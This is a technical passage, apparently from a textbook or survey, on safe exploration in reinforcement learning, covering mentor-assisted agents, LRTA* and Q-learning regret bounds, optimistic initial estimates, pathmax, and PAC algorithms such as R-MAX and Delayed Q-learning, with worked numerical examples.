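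SafeRTS never failed in the experiments, which is encouraging evidence about the method, but the theorem doesn't fully explain this result. The traffic game didn't meet all the theorem's conditions, since the agent didn't always start in a bunker. The experiments also used a slightly different rule for choosing moves from the one in the proof, because it seemed to perform better. Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019) later redesigned the method in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* and proved that the new version performs at least as well.

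### Asking someone who knows

An agent without a model or a test for safe states may still have access to a person who knows what to do. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn enough from watching, and otherwise takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs. They proved that the probability that Mentee hands over control falls to zero, and that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

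Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that subtracted 30 from the agent's reward on every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But Cohen and colleagues do not guarantee that Mentee is safe overall, because it could wrongly rate a fatal action as good and take it without deferring to the mentor.

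Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set out to limit that risk as well. In their model, an agent faces T situations in a row, and μₜ is the probability that its action in round t avoids a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Its chance of getting through all the rounds is the product:

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. The aim is for the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as T grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor falls to zero.

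Their first theorem shows that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 types of situation, all equally common. In each type, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent can't learn anything about one type from the mentor's answer for another. With 1,000 questions, it can cover at most a tenth of the types. It must guess in the remaining 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is less than 1 in 70,000.

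The positive result requires two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples in the ordinary setting, without catastrophes. The other assumption is *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

loss of safety from using the advice for s′ in s ≤ L × distance between s and s′

Here L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer if they are otherwise alike.

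The agent runs a standard learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. Before acting on a prediction, it checks whether the mentor has already recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and asks the mentor if not. It also asks occasionally at random to keep improving its predictions. The learning algorithm makes mistakes rare and the similarity check makes each one small, so the extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run goes towards zero as T grows.

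In that model, the agent's score depends only on how it handles the situations it meets. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to Markov decision processes, where one action can determine every later state. They compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into the shaft while the mentor reaches the hall is charged for every remaining step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a permanent mistake costs at most T. When the expected amount of irreversible damage shrinks to zero, multiplying it by about T still gives a regret that grows more slowly than T. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on both regret and the number of questions grow as:

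T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. For a million steps, this is about 32,000 if n = 1 but about 530,000 if n = 10, so with ten dimensions the agent might have to ask on more than half of its steps. Real tasks often need far more than ten.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs to observe the state completely and measure perfectly how similar two states are, and recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is still a major open problem. The guarantee also only compares the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor would eventually wreck the robot, an agent that does equally well will wreck it too.

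A mentor may also be unavailable. Liaw and Plaut (2026) study this case in *Learning When Not to Learn*, where a single action can lose any amount but the agent can abstain in any round. This setting fits a program that can decline a risky trade, but not a car at speed on a motorway, which cannot abstain.

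## Setting optimistic initial values when actions have fixed results

When an agent can undo every mistake and each action always has the same result, optimistic initial estimates are enough to bound its early losses. The simplest proof is for LRTA* (Learning Real-Time A*), Korf's algorithm for agents that must move before they finish planning. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic and also shows how much a better initial estimate helps.

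### LRTA* one move at a time

LRTA* keeps an estimate h(s) of the remaining cost from every state. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every action cost 1, so that the cost of a trip is its number of moves. The basic version knows where each action leads, looks one move ahead and repeats four steps:

1. If the current state s is a goal, stop.
2. Among the states that one action can reach from s, find the one with the lowest estimate. Call it s′, and break ties in any way.
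3. If h(s) is less than 1 + h(s′), raise it to that figure.
4. Move to s′ and go back to step 1.

Step 3 is justified because every route from s passes through a neighbour of s, and moving to that neighbour adds 1 to the route's length.

Suppose four rooms lie in a line, A–B–C–Goal, and a robot starts in B with every estimate of the distance to the goal set to 0. The true distances are 3 moves from A, 2 from B and 1 from C. From B, rooms A and C look equally good, and the robot happens to pick A. It raises B's estimate to 1 and goes to A, where the only exit leads back to B. It raises A's estimate to 2 and returns to B. C's estimate is still 0, which is lower than A's, so the robot goes to C and then to the goal. The trip takes 4 moves instead of 2.

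| | Robot in | h(A) | h(B) | h(C) | h(Goal) | Sum of estimates minus the estimate where the robot is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After move 1 | A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After move 2 | B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After move 3 | C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| After move 4 | Goal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

### Why the first trip has a limit

The last column goes up by 1 with every move. Koenig (1997) proved in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* that it always rises by at least 1 per move, and used this to put an upper bound on the length of the trip.

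Suppose the robot moves from s to s′. The update raises the sum of all estimates by new h(s) − old h(s). The estimate to subtract was old h(s) before the move and is h(s′) after it. The column therefore changes by:

[new h(s) − old h(s)] + old h(s) − h(s′) = new h(s) − h(s′) ≥ 1

The inequality holds because step 3 makes h(s) at least 1 + h(s′).

The column cannot rise forever if the initial estimates are admissible. As long as no neighbour's estimate exceeds its true cost, 1 + h(s′) cannot exceed the true cost from s, so the estimates stay admissible after every update. Their sum can never exceed the sum of the true costs, h*(s). Subtracting the column's initial value gives the bound:

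moves in the first trip ≤ Σ [h*(s) − h₀(s)] + h₀(start)

Here h₀ is the initial estimate and the sum runs over all states. In the example the bound is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6, and the robot took 4.

The bound is finite only if the agent can reach a goal from every state, since a single dead end makes the sum infinite. Every action must also change the state. If the robot pushes against a wall and stays where it is, the sum and the subtracted estimate can rise by the same amount, so their difference doesn't change. The designer can delete such actions because no shortest route uses them. If actions have different costs, the robot adds each action's cost instead of 1. The difference then rises by at least the cost of each move, and the same formula limits the total cost.

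Koenig proved the bound for a more general algorithm that also handles actions with several possible results. In that version, h*(s) is the number of moves the agent needs if the worst possible result happens every time. This avoids probabilities, but the agent plans as if an opponent chose each result, which may not be true.

### What a better initial estimate is worth

If the estimates are perfect, the sum in the bound is zero and the bound equals h*(start), the length of the shortest route. If every estimate is 0, the bound is the sum of all states' true distances to the goal. With n states, this is at most 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1), or n(n − 1)/2, because a state can be k moves from the goal only if other states lie at every shorter distance.

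LRTA* can be that slow. Koenig describes an environment in which the start has a direct action to every other state, including the goal, so the robot could reach the goal in one move. Each of the other states leads only to the state numbered just below it. If the robot breaks ties by choosing the lowest-numbered state, it tries state 2 and comes back, then state 3 and comes back through 2, and so on. With 100 states, it makes 4,950 moves to reach the goal.

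Most problems are easier than this, and a designer usually knows something about them. A common way to get an admissible estimate is to drop one of the rules and find the length of the shortest solution to the easier problem, since removing a restriction can't make the shortest solution longer. In the Eight Puzzle, the *Manhattan distance* is the number of moves needed if tiles could slide over one another. *Gaschnig's heuristic* is the number needed if any tile could jump into the empty square, and the *tiles-out-of-order* heuristic is the number needed if any tile could jump to any square, occupied or not.

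Koenig ran LRTA* from 25,000 random starting positions with each of these estimates, breaking ties at random:

| Initial estimate | Bound on moves (average) | Moves taken (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 3,901,468 | 85,570 |
| Tiles out of order | 2,611,235 | 1,410 |
| Gaschnig's heuristic | 2,440,308 | 2,236 |
| Manhattan distance | 1,240,363 | 327 |

The bound was between 46 and about 3,800 times the actual figure. It adds up the possible corrections for all 181,440 positions, while a robot with a good estimate visits only a few hundred of them. The actual figure cannot exceed the bound, whatever the start position and however ties are broken.

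In the middle rows, LRTA* needed over 50% more moves with Gaschnig's heuristic than with the count of misplaced tiles, even though Gaschnig's heuristic is closer to the true costs overall and has a lower bound. More accurate estimates reliably lower the bound, but they can make the typical trip longer.

### Repeated trips

Korf proved that LRTA* also improves over repeated trips. If the robot keeps its corrected estimates from one trip to the next, they converge to the true costs along every shortest route from a starting state to a goal. The theorem requires admissible initial estimates. The robot must also break ties at random, since otherwise it could repeat one good route forever and never discover the others. If there are several starting states, each trip must start from one chosen at random.

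On the line of four rooms, the second trip from B takes 2 moves. Room A now has an estimate of 2 and C an estimate of 1, so the robot goes to C, raising B's estimate to its true value of 2. The third trip changes no estimates. Room A keeps its estimate of 2 permanently, although its true value is 3, because the robot always chooses C, which has the lower estimate.

Korf's theorem gives no number of trips, but the argument behind the first-trip bound extends to supply a limit on the total waste. Putting the robot back at the start lowers the last column of the table by h(start), which is at most h*(start), the length of the best possible trip. Only the moves beyond that length use up the column's limited room to rise. Over any number of trips:

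total moves in excess of the shortest routes ≤ Σ [h*(s) − h₀(s)]

This is a bound on regret that doesn't grow with time. It also limits how many trips can be longer than necessary, since each wastes at least one move. In the example, the limit is 6 and the robot wasted 2 moves.

The guarantee does not limit when the waste occurs. After a hundred perfect trips, the robot can still break a tie by taking a side route that it has never tried and whose estimates are far too low. A long run of good trips therefore doesn't show that learning has finished, unless the robot has no ties left to break or all the tied routes are equally good.

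### When the agent must try an action to see where it leads

LRTA* compares the neighbouring states before it moves, so it has to know which state each action leads to. One-step Q-learning can do without this knowledge. When results are fixed, one observation of an action is as good as many, and the learning rate α can be 1. If the agent receives a reward of −1 for every action and does not discount, the update is:

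new Q(s,a) = −1 + the highest Q-value in s′

All entries start at 0, and the goal's entries stay at 0. Every action has a true value of −1 or less, so 0 is optimistic for all of them.

The argument for LRTA* carries over with one entry per action instead of one per state. Write each Q-value as a cost, −Q(s,a). The sum of these costs over the whole table, minus the lowest one in the current state, rises by exactly 1 per move. It can never exceed the sum of the true costs, so:

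moves to reach the goal ≤ Σ [1 + h*(s′)], summed over every action in every non-goal state

An environment with n states can have about n different actions in each, and each action can lead to a state up to n − 1 moves from the goal. The bound therefore grows as n³, while the bound for LRTA* grows as n². Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this growth rate is tight. Discounting does not change it, because the agent still ranks its actions in the same order and so makes the same choices.

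The extra factor of n arises because the agent doesn't know where its actions lead, and a better algorithm cannot avoid it in general. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons describe a row of states in which every state has one action leading forward and one leading back to each earlier state. The agent can't tell these actions apart before trying them. In the worst case, it tries all the backward actions in each state before the forward one and has to walk up the row again after each, which takes n³/6 − n/6 moves. With 21 states that is 1,540 moves, while LRTA*, which can look up where actions lead, never needs more than 210 in any environment of that size.

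Remembering the results of actions can still save many moves in some environments. Koenig and Simmons studied a variant of Q-learning that builds a map as it explores. It tries unknown actions in the same order as ordinary Q-learning but takes the shortest known path to the next one, so it never needs more moves if both versions break ties the same way. In one family of environments with 101 states, ordinary Q-learning can need 62,475 moves, while the version with a map needs at most 3,974. However, the version with a map requires more computation between moves.

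### Why zero is sometimes optimistic and sometimes not

Designers often describe the same task instead with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a reward of 0 for any other action, and a discount factor below 1 so that shorter routes are worth more. The best policy is the same, but the true Q-values are now positive, so an initial value of 0 is pessimistic.

Until the agent first reaches the goal, every update combines a reward of 0 with a next value of 0, so the table doesn't change and the agent has no record of what it has tried. It may loop forever if it breaks ties by a fixed rule, and it wanders at random if it breaks them randomly.

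Koenig uses a *reset chain* to show how long this can take. Suppose 21 states lie in a row with the start at one end and the goal at the other. The start has a single action, which leads forward. Each of the next 19 states has two actions, one leading forward and one leading all the way back to the start. To reach the goal, the agent has to choose correctly 19 times in a row. With random choices, the expected number of moves is:

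3 × 2¹⁹ − 2 = 1,572,862

With a reward of −1 per action and the same initial value of 0, the bound from the previous formula applies. Reaching the goal through the forward actions takes at least 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 1 moves, which add up to 210. Through each of the 19 reset actions it takes at least 21 moves, one to reset and 20 from the start, which adds 399. The optimistic learner therefore needs at most 609 moves, however it breaks ties. Adding one more state to the chain would roughly double the random agent's expected time but add only 62 moves to the bound.

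An alternative is to keep the reward at the goal and start every Q-value at 1, as though each action led straight there. The agent then makes the same choices as an agent penalized 1 per action, provided both break ties the same way. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that either change removes the exponential growth. The growth came from the choice of initial values relative to the rewards, although earlier work had concluded that learning from scratch was exponentially slow on such tasks without special exploration methods.

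Whether an initial value is optimistic depends on how the task assigns rewards. A table of zeros is optimistic if each step gives a reward of −1. If a programmer changes this to a single reward of 1 at the goal, the same zeros become pessimistic and the guarantee no longer holds.

Systematic exploration can still be slow without optimistic initial values. In the late 1940s, Claude Shannon built an electronic mouse that explored a maze by always taking the action it had tried least often in its current position. Unlike random choice, this rule is certain to reach the goal within a finite number of moves. On the reset chain, however, Koenig found that when ties are broken badly, the rule takes exactly 1,572,862 moves, the same number that random choice needs on average. The rule doesn't take the results of past actions into account, so it tries the reset action as often as the forward one in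 every state, even though resetting has always turned out badly.

Random choice can also be slow when each mistake causes only a short setback. In what Koenig calls a *quicksand* environment, each wrong action moves the agent back by only one state, but there are two wrong actions for every right one. With 21 states, random choice needs 4,194,240 moves on average, even more than on the reset chain. The bound for the optimistic learner is 666. An agent that can undo each mistake in a single move may still take impractically long to reach the goal, so a designer has to check how the agent learns from mistakes as well as whether they are reversible.

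### Going over the same ground

An optimistic agent can still waste a large share of its moves, and the environment need not be contrived for this to happen. In *Exploring Unknown Environments with Real-Time Search or Reinforcement Learning*, Koenig gives the example of a plain corridor two squares wide. The robot begins in one corner, the goal is at the far end of the same side, and every estimate is 0. With unlucky ties, LRTA* goes partway down one side of the corridor and back up the other, and then does it again, taking a total of:

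3n²/16 − 3/4 moves

where n is the number of squares. (The formula holds when n leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 4.) For 10 squares this is 18 moves instead of 4. For 102 squares it is 1,950 instead of 50.

Researchers call such repeated revisiting *scrubbing*. It makes video game characters look foolish and drains the batteries of robots. Sturtevant and Bulitko proved in *Reaching the Goal in Real-Time Heuristic Search* that LRTA* must scrub on many maps if it breaks ties badly enough.

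Suppose a robot's straight-line distance estimates lead it into a corner behind a wall. To get out, it has to cross squares whose initial estimates are higher than the corner's by some amount Δ. With sufficiently bad tie-breaking, the robot turns back each time until it has raised the corner's estimate by at least Δ. It also has to raise the estimates of nearby squares. In this setting the estimates are consistent, so neighbouring ones never differ by more than 1, and the estimate of a square r moves from the corner has to rise by at least Δ − 2r.

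On an open two-dimensional map, the number of affected squares grows as Δ² and the total increase in their estimates grows as Δ³. One move can add at most 2 to that total, so the number of moves must grow at least as fast as Δ³. If the map's length and width double and Δ doubles with them, there are four times as many squares but at least about eight times as many moves, so the robot visits the average square about twice as often. The upper bound on LRTA*'s first trip also grows about eightfold, because there are four times as many states and each can be twice as far from the goal. A sharper proof could therefore lower the bound on such maps only by a constant factor, unless it assumed better tie-breaking.

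The proof requires unfavourable tie-breaking, equal costs and a lookahead of one move, but Sturtevant and Bulitko found much the same behaviour without these conditions. When they broke ties at random on a map with a corner-shaped wall, the corner's estimate still ended below the predicted level in only 18% of runs. They also fitted curves by eye to the distance the agent travelled in 600 route-finding problems from the game *Dragon Age: Origins*, all with shortest routes of length 400 to 404. For problems in which the agent had to raise some estimate by 100, the curves give a distance of about 270,000 with a lookahead of 1, 38,000 with a lookahead of 10 and 6,400 with a lookahead of 100. Even the distance with a lookahead of 100 is about 16 times the length of the shortest route.

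More lookahead does not remove the problem on an unknown map, because the robot can't plan through places it hasn't seen. A robot that always heads for the nearest unvisited place is running LRTA* with every initial estimate at 0 and as much lookahead as the unknown map allows. Koenig showed that this strategy is worse than depth-first search on maps that consist of a long central path with side branches of different lengths. The robot sees the ends of the branches on its first pass but doesn't visit them. It then goes up and down the central path repeatedly, each time visiting the ends of somewhat longer branches.

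LRTA* needs slightly more moves than depth-first search. Koenig's formulas give 207 moves on a map of 80 places, or 2.6 per place, and 31,253 moves on a map of 9,612 places, or 3.3 per place. Depth-first search walks along each link at most twice, so it needs fewer than 2 moves per place on any map. Koenig doesn't conclude that designers should always prefer depth-first search, since LRTA* can use a heuristic to head towards the goal, and a robot using it can break off to recharge its batteries and start again from the charging station. Changing depth-first search to do the same would make it less simple.

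### Lookahead and the proofs of 2025 and 2026

Korf described LRTA* for any depth of lookahead and argued that it always reaches a goal if the number of states is finite, all costs are positive, and a goal is reachable from every state. *Learning, Commitment, and Completeness in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Thomas and Ruml, 2026) identifies a gap in this argument. With a lookahead of more than one move, the algorithm as Korf first described it can move back and forth forever, even if all its estimates are admissible.

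Their example has six squares in a row with estimates of 5, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 5, and the paths to the goal start at the two ends. The robot stands on the fourth square and looks two moves ahead. Going left gives a total of 3 (two moves plus an estimate of 1), and going right gives 7 (two moves plus an estimate of 5). The lower total is 3, so the robot leaves the fourth square's estimate at 3 and steps left. The third square is the mirror image of the fourth, so the robot then steps back to the right. No estimate ever changes, and the robot moves between these two squares forever.

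Korf had reused a proof for an older algorithm, RTA*, which always leaves a state with a higher estimate than that of the state it moves to. LRTA* with a deeper lookahead does not always do this. The failure requires estimates that are admissible but inconsistent, like the ones here that drop from 3 to 1 in a single move. With a lookahead of one move, LRTA* avoids the failure and the bound on the first trip holds. Koenig's bound for deeper lookahead also holds, because his algorithm updates every state it has searched, not only the robot's current state.

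The fix, called *pathmax*, uses the highest total anywhere along the path instead of the total at its end. After one move to the left, the total is 1 + 3 = 4, and after two moves it is 2 + 1 = 3, so the path's value is 4. The robot raises its estimate from 3 to 4, and by repeating this it eventually gets out. Thomas and Ruml proved that LRTA* with this change always reaches a goal. If the initial estimates are admissible and the robot makes repeated trips under conditions like Korf's, its estimates also converge to the true costs along the shortest routes.

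Their proof covers a whole class of algorithms, which they call CaRTA. It complements an earlier class, CaRLA, from Thomas and Ruml (2025), in *Real-time Cost-algebraic Heuristic Search*. The purpose of both is to spare researchers from writing a new proof for every new search algorithm. The two classes divide the work differently:

| | CaRLA (2025) | CaRTA (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the agent must correct | Those of every state it searched | Only that of its current state, using pathmax |
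| Where the agent may head | Towards any state on the edge of the search with a lower estimate than its own | Only towards the state on the edge with the lowest total cost |

An agent with little time to think can therefore do less updating if it follows a stricter rule for choosing its moves.

Both proofs allow costs that are not ordinary numbers, as long as those costs can be combined and compared according to a few rules. For example, a robot crossing a street might need 10 seconds if it leaves now and 45 if it leaves just after the lights change, so its estimate has to be a function of time. Thomas and Ruml checked three published algorithms for planning among moving obstacles and showed that one always reaches its goal. The other two had the same flaw as LRTA* and needed the same repair.

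An agent in either class does not need admissible initial estimates to reach a goal eventually. The proof for CaRLA starts from the assumption that the agent circulates forever within some set of states. Estimates in that set that are too high compared with those just outside it come down within a finite number of rounds. The lowest incorrect estimates then keep rising until the estimates at every state in the set direct the agent towards an exit, and it has to leave.

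This guarantee sets no time limit, and the agent can take a long time. In one of Thomas and Ruml's examples, the only path to the goal passes through a state that is one move from it but has a high initial estimate, k. The agent moves back and forth between two neighbouring states whose estimates start at 0, raising them a little each time, and has to update the first about k/2 times before it tries the right way. If k is a million, one wrong initial estimate makes a two-move trip take about a million moves. The bound on the first trip rules this out only because it requires every initial estimate to be admissible.

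## Keeping estimates optimistic when results are random

The bounds on LRTA* and Q-learning hold because no update pushes an optimistic estimate below the true value. When an action can have several results, one unlucky result can push its estimate below the true value, and a greedy agent may never try the action again.

### How one failed delivery can end exploration

Suppose the lift still earns the delivery robot 0.5 every time. The corridor now leads straight to the customer, who is at home for 80% of deliveries. The robot earns 1 if the customer is there to accept the parcel and 0 otherwise. Both routes end the job, so the corridor's true Q-value is 0.8. The robot is greedy, starts both estimates at 1 and uses a learning rate of α = 0.5.

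Successful trips leave the corridor's estimate at 1, and the first failure, which happens on the fifth corridor trip on average, halves it to 0.5. The lift's estimate moves down from 1 towards 0.5 but always stays slightly above it, so the robot takes the lift on every delivery after the failure and loses 0.3 each time.

Lim and DeJong (2005), in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem "sticking", a term they take from Kaelbling. The usual workaround is to make some choices at random, but they point out that nobody knows how best to balance random and greedy choices. The alternative is to make each estimate depend on many results, so that a short run of bad luck can't ruin it.

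### A small, constant learning rate

The simplest way to keep estimates optimistic is to lower the learning rate, α. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 0.8 for the corridor would fall below 0.5 only after five failures in a row, which have a probability of 1 in 3,125. With α = 0.01, it would take 47. But a low rate also means that estimates that are too high take longer to correct. The lift's estimate falls from 1 to below 0.8 after one visit if α = 0.5, and after 51 visits if α = 0.01.

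Lim and DeJong worked out how small α has to be. They relax the definition of admissibility, so that Q-learning counts as admissible if, after every update, with probability at least 1 − δ:

Q(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a) − ε for every state s and action a

They proved that Q-learning meets this condition if the initial estimates are optimistic and the learning rate is constant and no larger than:

α = 2ε²(1−γ)² / (Vmax² × ln(2/δ))

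Here Vmax is the largest possible value. With γ = 0.9, Vmax = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this gives α ≈ 0.000054. At that rate, an estimate takes about 12,800 visits to move halfway to the true value, and halving the margin ε would quadruple that number.

The 5% risk applies to each update separately, so the risk over a whole run is higher. The designer can lower it without shrinking α much, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. To keep the total risk at 5% over a million updates, the designer would divide δ by a million, which makes α less than five times smaller. A more serious gap is that Lim and DeJong could not prove how quickly the agent corrects its initial overestimates. Their theorem limits the risk that bad luck will make the agent underestimate good actions, but it does not bound the agent's total loss.

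One experiment compared optimistic and pessimistic initial estimates. The agent started in the middle of a row of states with a goal at each end. To reach the goal worth 10, it had to choose the same action at every step, and that action succeeded with probability 0.8. Every other action moved it back towards the goal worth 1 with probability 0.99. Learners with pessimistic estimates quickly settled on the worse goal, even though they chose a random action 10% of the time, and took an extremely large number of trials to switch to the better one. They learned more slowly than an agent that chose every action at random. Learners with optimistic estimates did far better, and their advantage grew exponentially with the number of states.

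In a similar test with only one goal, learners with pessimistic but non-zero estimates did slightly better than optimistic ones, since they had less overestimation to correct and no inferior goal to settle on. On two simulated control problems, swinging up a jointed arm and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, the advantage of optimism grew as Lim and DeJong made the task harder.

The tests with one and two goals used a learning rate α of 0.05. If γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a margin ε of about three times the largest possible value at that rate, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The results are evidence for starting with high estimates, but they don't test the theorem.

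### When the agent knows the odds

Bad luck cannot mislead an agent that knows the probability of every result. Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), the algorithm by Barto and colleagues that extends Korf's method to random results, updates each estimate with an average over all possible next states:

new Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) × the highest Q-value in s′

For the corridor this gives 0.8 after the first trip, whether or not the customer was at home. If every estimate on the right-hand side is at least its true value, the new estimate is too, so RTDP is certain to stay optimistic.

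RTDP needs a model, but it otherwise behaves like a learner, acting greedily and correcting only the estimates for actions it takes. Strehl and colleagues analysed it as a learner, using a version that updates an estimate only if the update lowers it by at least ε(1−γ). Each estimate starts at 1/(1−γ) and can't fall below 0, so it can change at most 1/(ε(1−γ)²) times. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each of the 20 estimates can change at most 1,000 times, for a total of at most 20,000 changes.

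To get from a limit on changes to a limit on bad steps, consider what the agent will do next. If it is unlikely to change any estimate soon, its estimates are nearly consistent with what will happen, so it will collect about as much reward as they predict. Since the estimates are optimistic, that is close to the best possible. In a later paper, Strehl and colleagues put this as an inequality:

V^A(s) ≥ V*(s) − 3ε − 2Vmax × P(W)

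Here V^A(s) is what the learner can expect from state s, and W is the event that it changes an estimate, or tries an action it doesn't yet know well, within a certain number of steps. In the example that number is 46. If the learner's policy is more than 0.4 below the best, P(W) must be at least 0.5%. Each bad step therefore brings a small chance of using up one of the 20,000 changes, and the bad steps have to run out. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their number is at most:

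SA / (ε²(1−γ)⁴)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. This comes to 20 million in the example. Strehl and colleagues left open whether the original RTDP, which goes on making ever smaller corrections, has a similar guarantee.

### Replacing the average with a sample

Averaging over every possible next state is slow if there are many of them. Rand-RTDP instead draws m random results from the model and adds a small bonus, ε₁:

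new Q(s,a) = average of m samples of [r + γ × the highest Q-value in s′] + ε₁

Without the bonus, a sample average would fall below the true average about half the time, and the estimate could stop being optimistic. With the bonus, the estimate stays optimistic unless the sample average is more than ε₁ too low, which is very unlikely if m is large. As in the modified RTDP, the algorithm updates an estimate only if the update lowers it by at least ε₁. The bound on bad steps grows at the same rate.

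In tests on random environments with 500 states, the best policy earned 982 more than random choice over 50,000 steps. RTDP achieved 36% of that gain, while Rand-RTDP with 30 samples achieved 24% with about a third of the computation. The theorem doesn't cover these runs, since its formula gives m ≈ 456,000 samples for the same ε₁ and a 5% risk of failure.

### Learning the odds from experience

An agent without a model has to collect its samples by acting. R-MAX, an algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz, leaves each Q-value at its initial estimate U(s,a) until the agent has taken that action m times in that state. It then replaces U(s,a) with a value calculated from the average reward and the observed frequency of each next state. After each change, it works out the best plan from the mix of calculated and initial values. That plan either earns close to the maximum or leads the agent to an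 action it hasn't yet tried m times.

With m = 100, the robot tries each route 100 times. The chance that the corridor's average is then below 0.5 is less than 1 in 65 million. The robot loses 0.3 on each of the 100 deliveries by lift, 30 in total, and uses the corridor from then on.

In longer tasks m has to be much larger, because small errors in the estimated probabilities add up over many steps. For 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula by Strehl and colleagues gives an m of about 16 million, before multiplying by a constant factor.

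R-MAX also must store how often each action led to each next state, which can take S²A numbers. Delayed Q-learning avoids this by using the same update as Rand-RTDP, but with real experience instead of samples from a model. It collects m results for an action, averages them, adds the bonus, and changes the estimate only if that lowers it enough. If an attempt fails and no other estimate has changed in the meantime, the agent stops collecting results for that action until another estimate changes. In the example, the settings in the proof require about 81 million visits per attempt.

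Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits on the number of bad steps are:

| Algorithm | Limit | 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶) | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Delayed Q-learning | SA / (ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | 2 × 10¹³ |

At one step per second, 2 × 10¹¹ steps take more than 6,000 years. Delayed Q-learning has the lower limit only in large environments, in this case those with more than 1,000 states. Its limit grows in proportion to S instead of S². *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online timeline of such results, points out that this is less experience than it takes to describe the environment. An agent can therefore learn to act well without learning all the transition probabilities.

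Strehl and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For a broad class of algorithms, the number of bad steps in the hardest environments must grow at least as fast as (SA/ε²) × ln(S/δ). In the example, this expression is about 10,600, more than seven orders of magnitude below the limit for R-MAX. They acknowledge that their upper bounds can be too conservative for environments found in practice. Such a guarantee shows that losses are finite and how they grow, but it is of little use for setting a budget.

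### What a better initial estimate saves

The figures above assume that every estimate starts at 1/(1−γ). Strehl and colleagues also state the limits in terms of the actual initial estimates:

R-MAX: Vmax³ × S × (number of pairs with U(s,a) ≥ V*(s) − ε) / (ε³(1−γ)³)

Delayed Q-learning: Vmax³ × Σ max(0, U(s,a) − V*(s)) / (ε⁴(1−γ)⁴)

The sum runs over all state-action pairs, and Vmax can be the highest initial estimate. The sum resembles the one in the bound for LRTA* because it adds up how far the initial estimates exceed the true values.

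Suppose that in each of 10 states one action earns 0.4 and the other earns nothing, and that the choice doesn't affect which states come next. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 4 and 3.6. A designer who knows more about the task can start with lower estimates:

| Initial estimates (better action, worse action) | R-MAX | Delayed Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| 5, 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
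| 5, 3.7 | 1.25 × 10¹⁰ | 1.25 × 10¹¹ |
| 4.1, 3.7 | 6.9 × 10⁹ | 6.9 × 10⁹ |

In the last two rows, neither formula includes the worse action, because a greedy agent never tries an action whose initial estimate is below the better action's value. Delayed Q-learning benefits more than R-MAX from accurate estimates because its limit depends on the size of each overestimate, while R-MAX's limit depends mostly on how many actions still look worth trying.

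### Bonuses that shrink with experience

R-MAX treats an action as completely unknown until visit m and as known from then on. Most newer algorithms instead add a bonus that shrinks gradually as the agent gains experience. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version of Q-learning by Jin and colleagues for tasks with episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Every estimate starts at H. On visit n to an action, the update is:

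new Q = (1 − η) × old Q + η × [r + the highest Q-value in s′ + b]

η = (H + 1)/(H + n)

b = c × √(H³ × ln(SAT/δ)/n)

Here c is a constant and T is the total number of steps. The agent keeps separate estimates for each step of the episode and caps the value of the next state at H. The bonus halves when the number of visits quadruples.

The learning rate η is 1 on the first visit, so the first update erases the initial estimate and only the bonus keeps later estimates optimistic. With H = 10, the rate then falls to 0.55 on the tenth visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. An ordinary average, with a rate of 1/n, would fall faster and give too much weight to early results, which rely on estimates for later steps that were still far too high. With η, the total influence of one such error on later estimates is only 1 + 1/H times its size, so errors passed back through all H steps of an episode grow by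 a factor of at most e, about 2.7.

If the estimates are optimistic, the agent's regret can't exceed the amount by which it overestimates its own policy:

V*(start) − (value of the agent's policy) ≤ (agent's estimate) − (value of the agent's policy)

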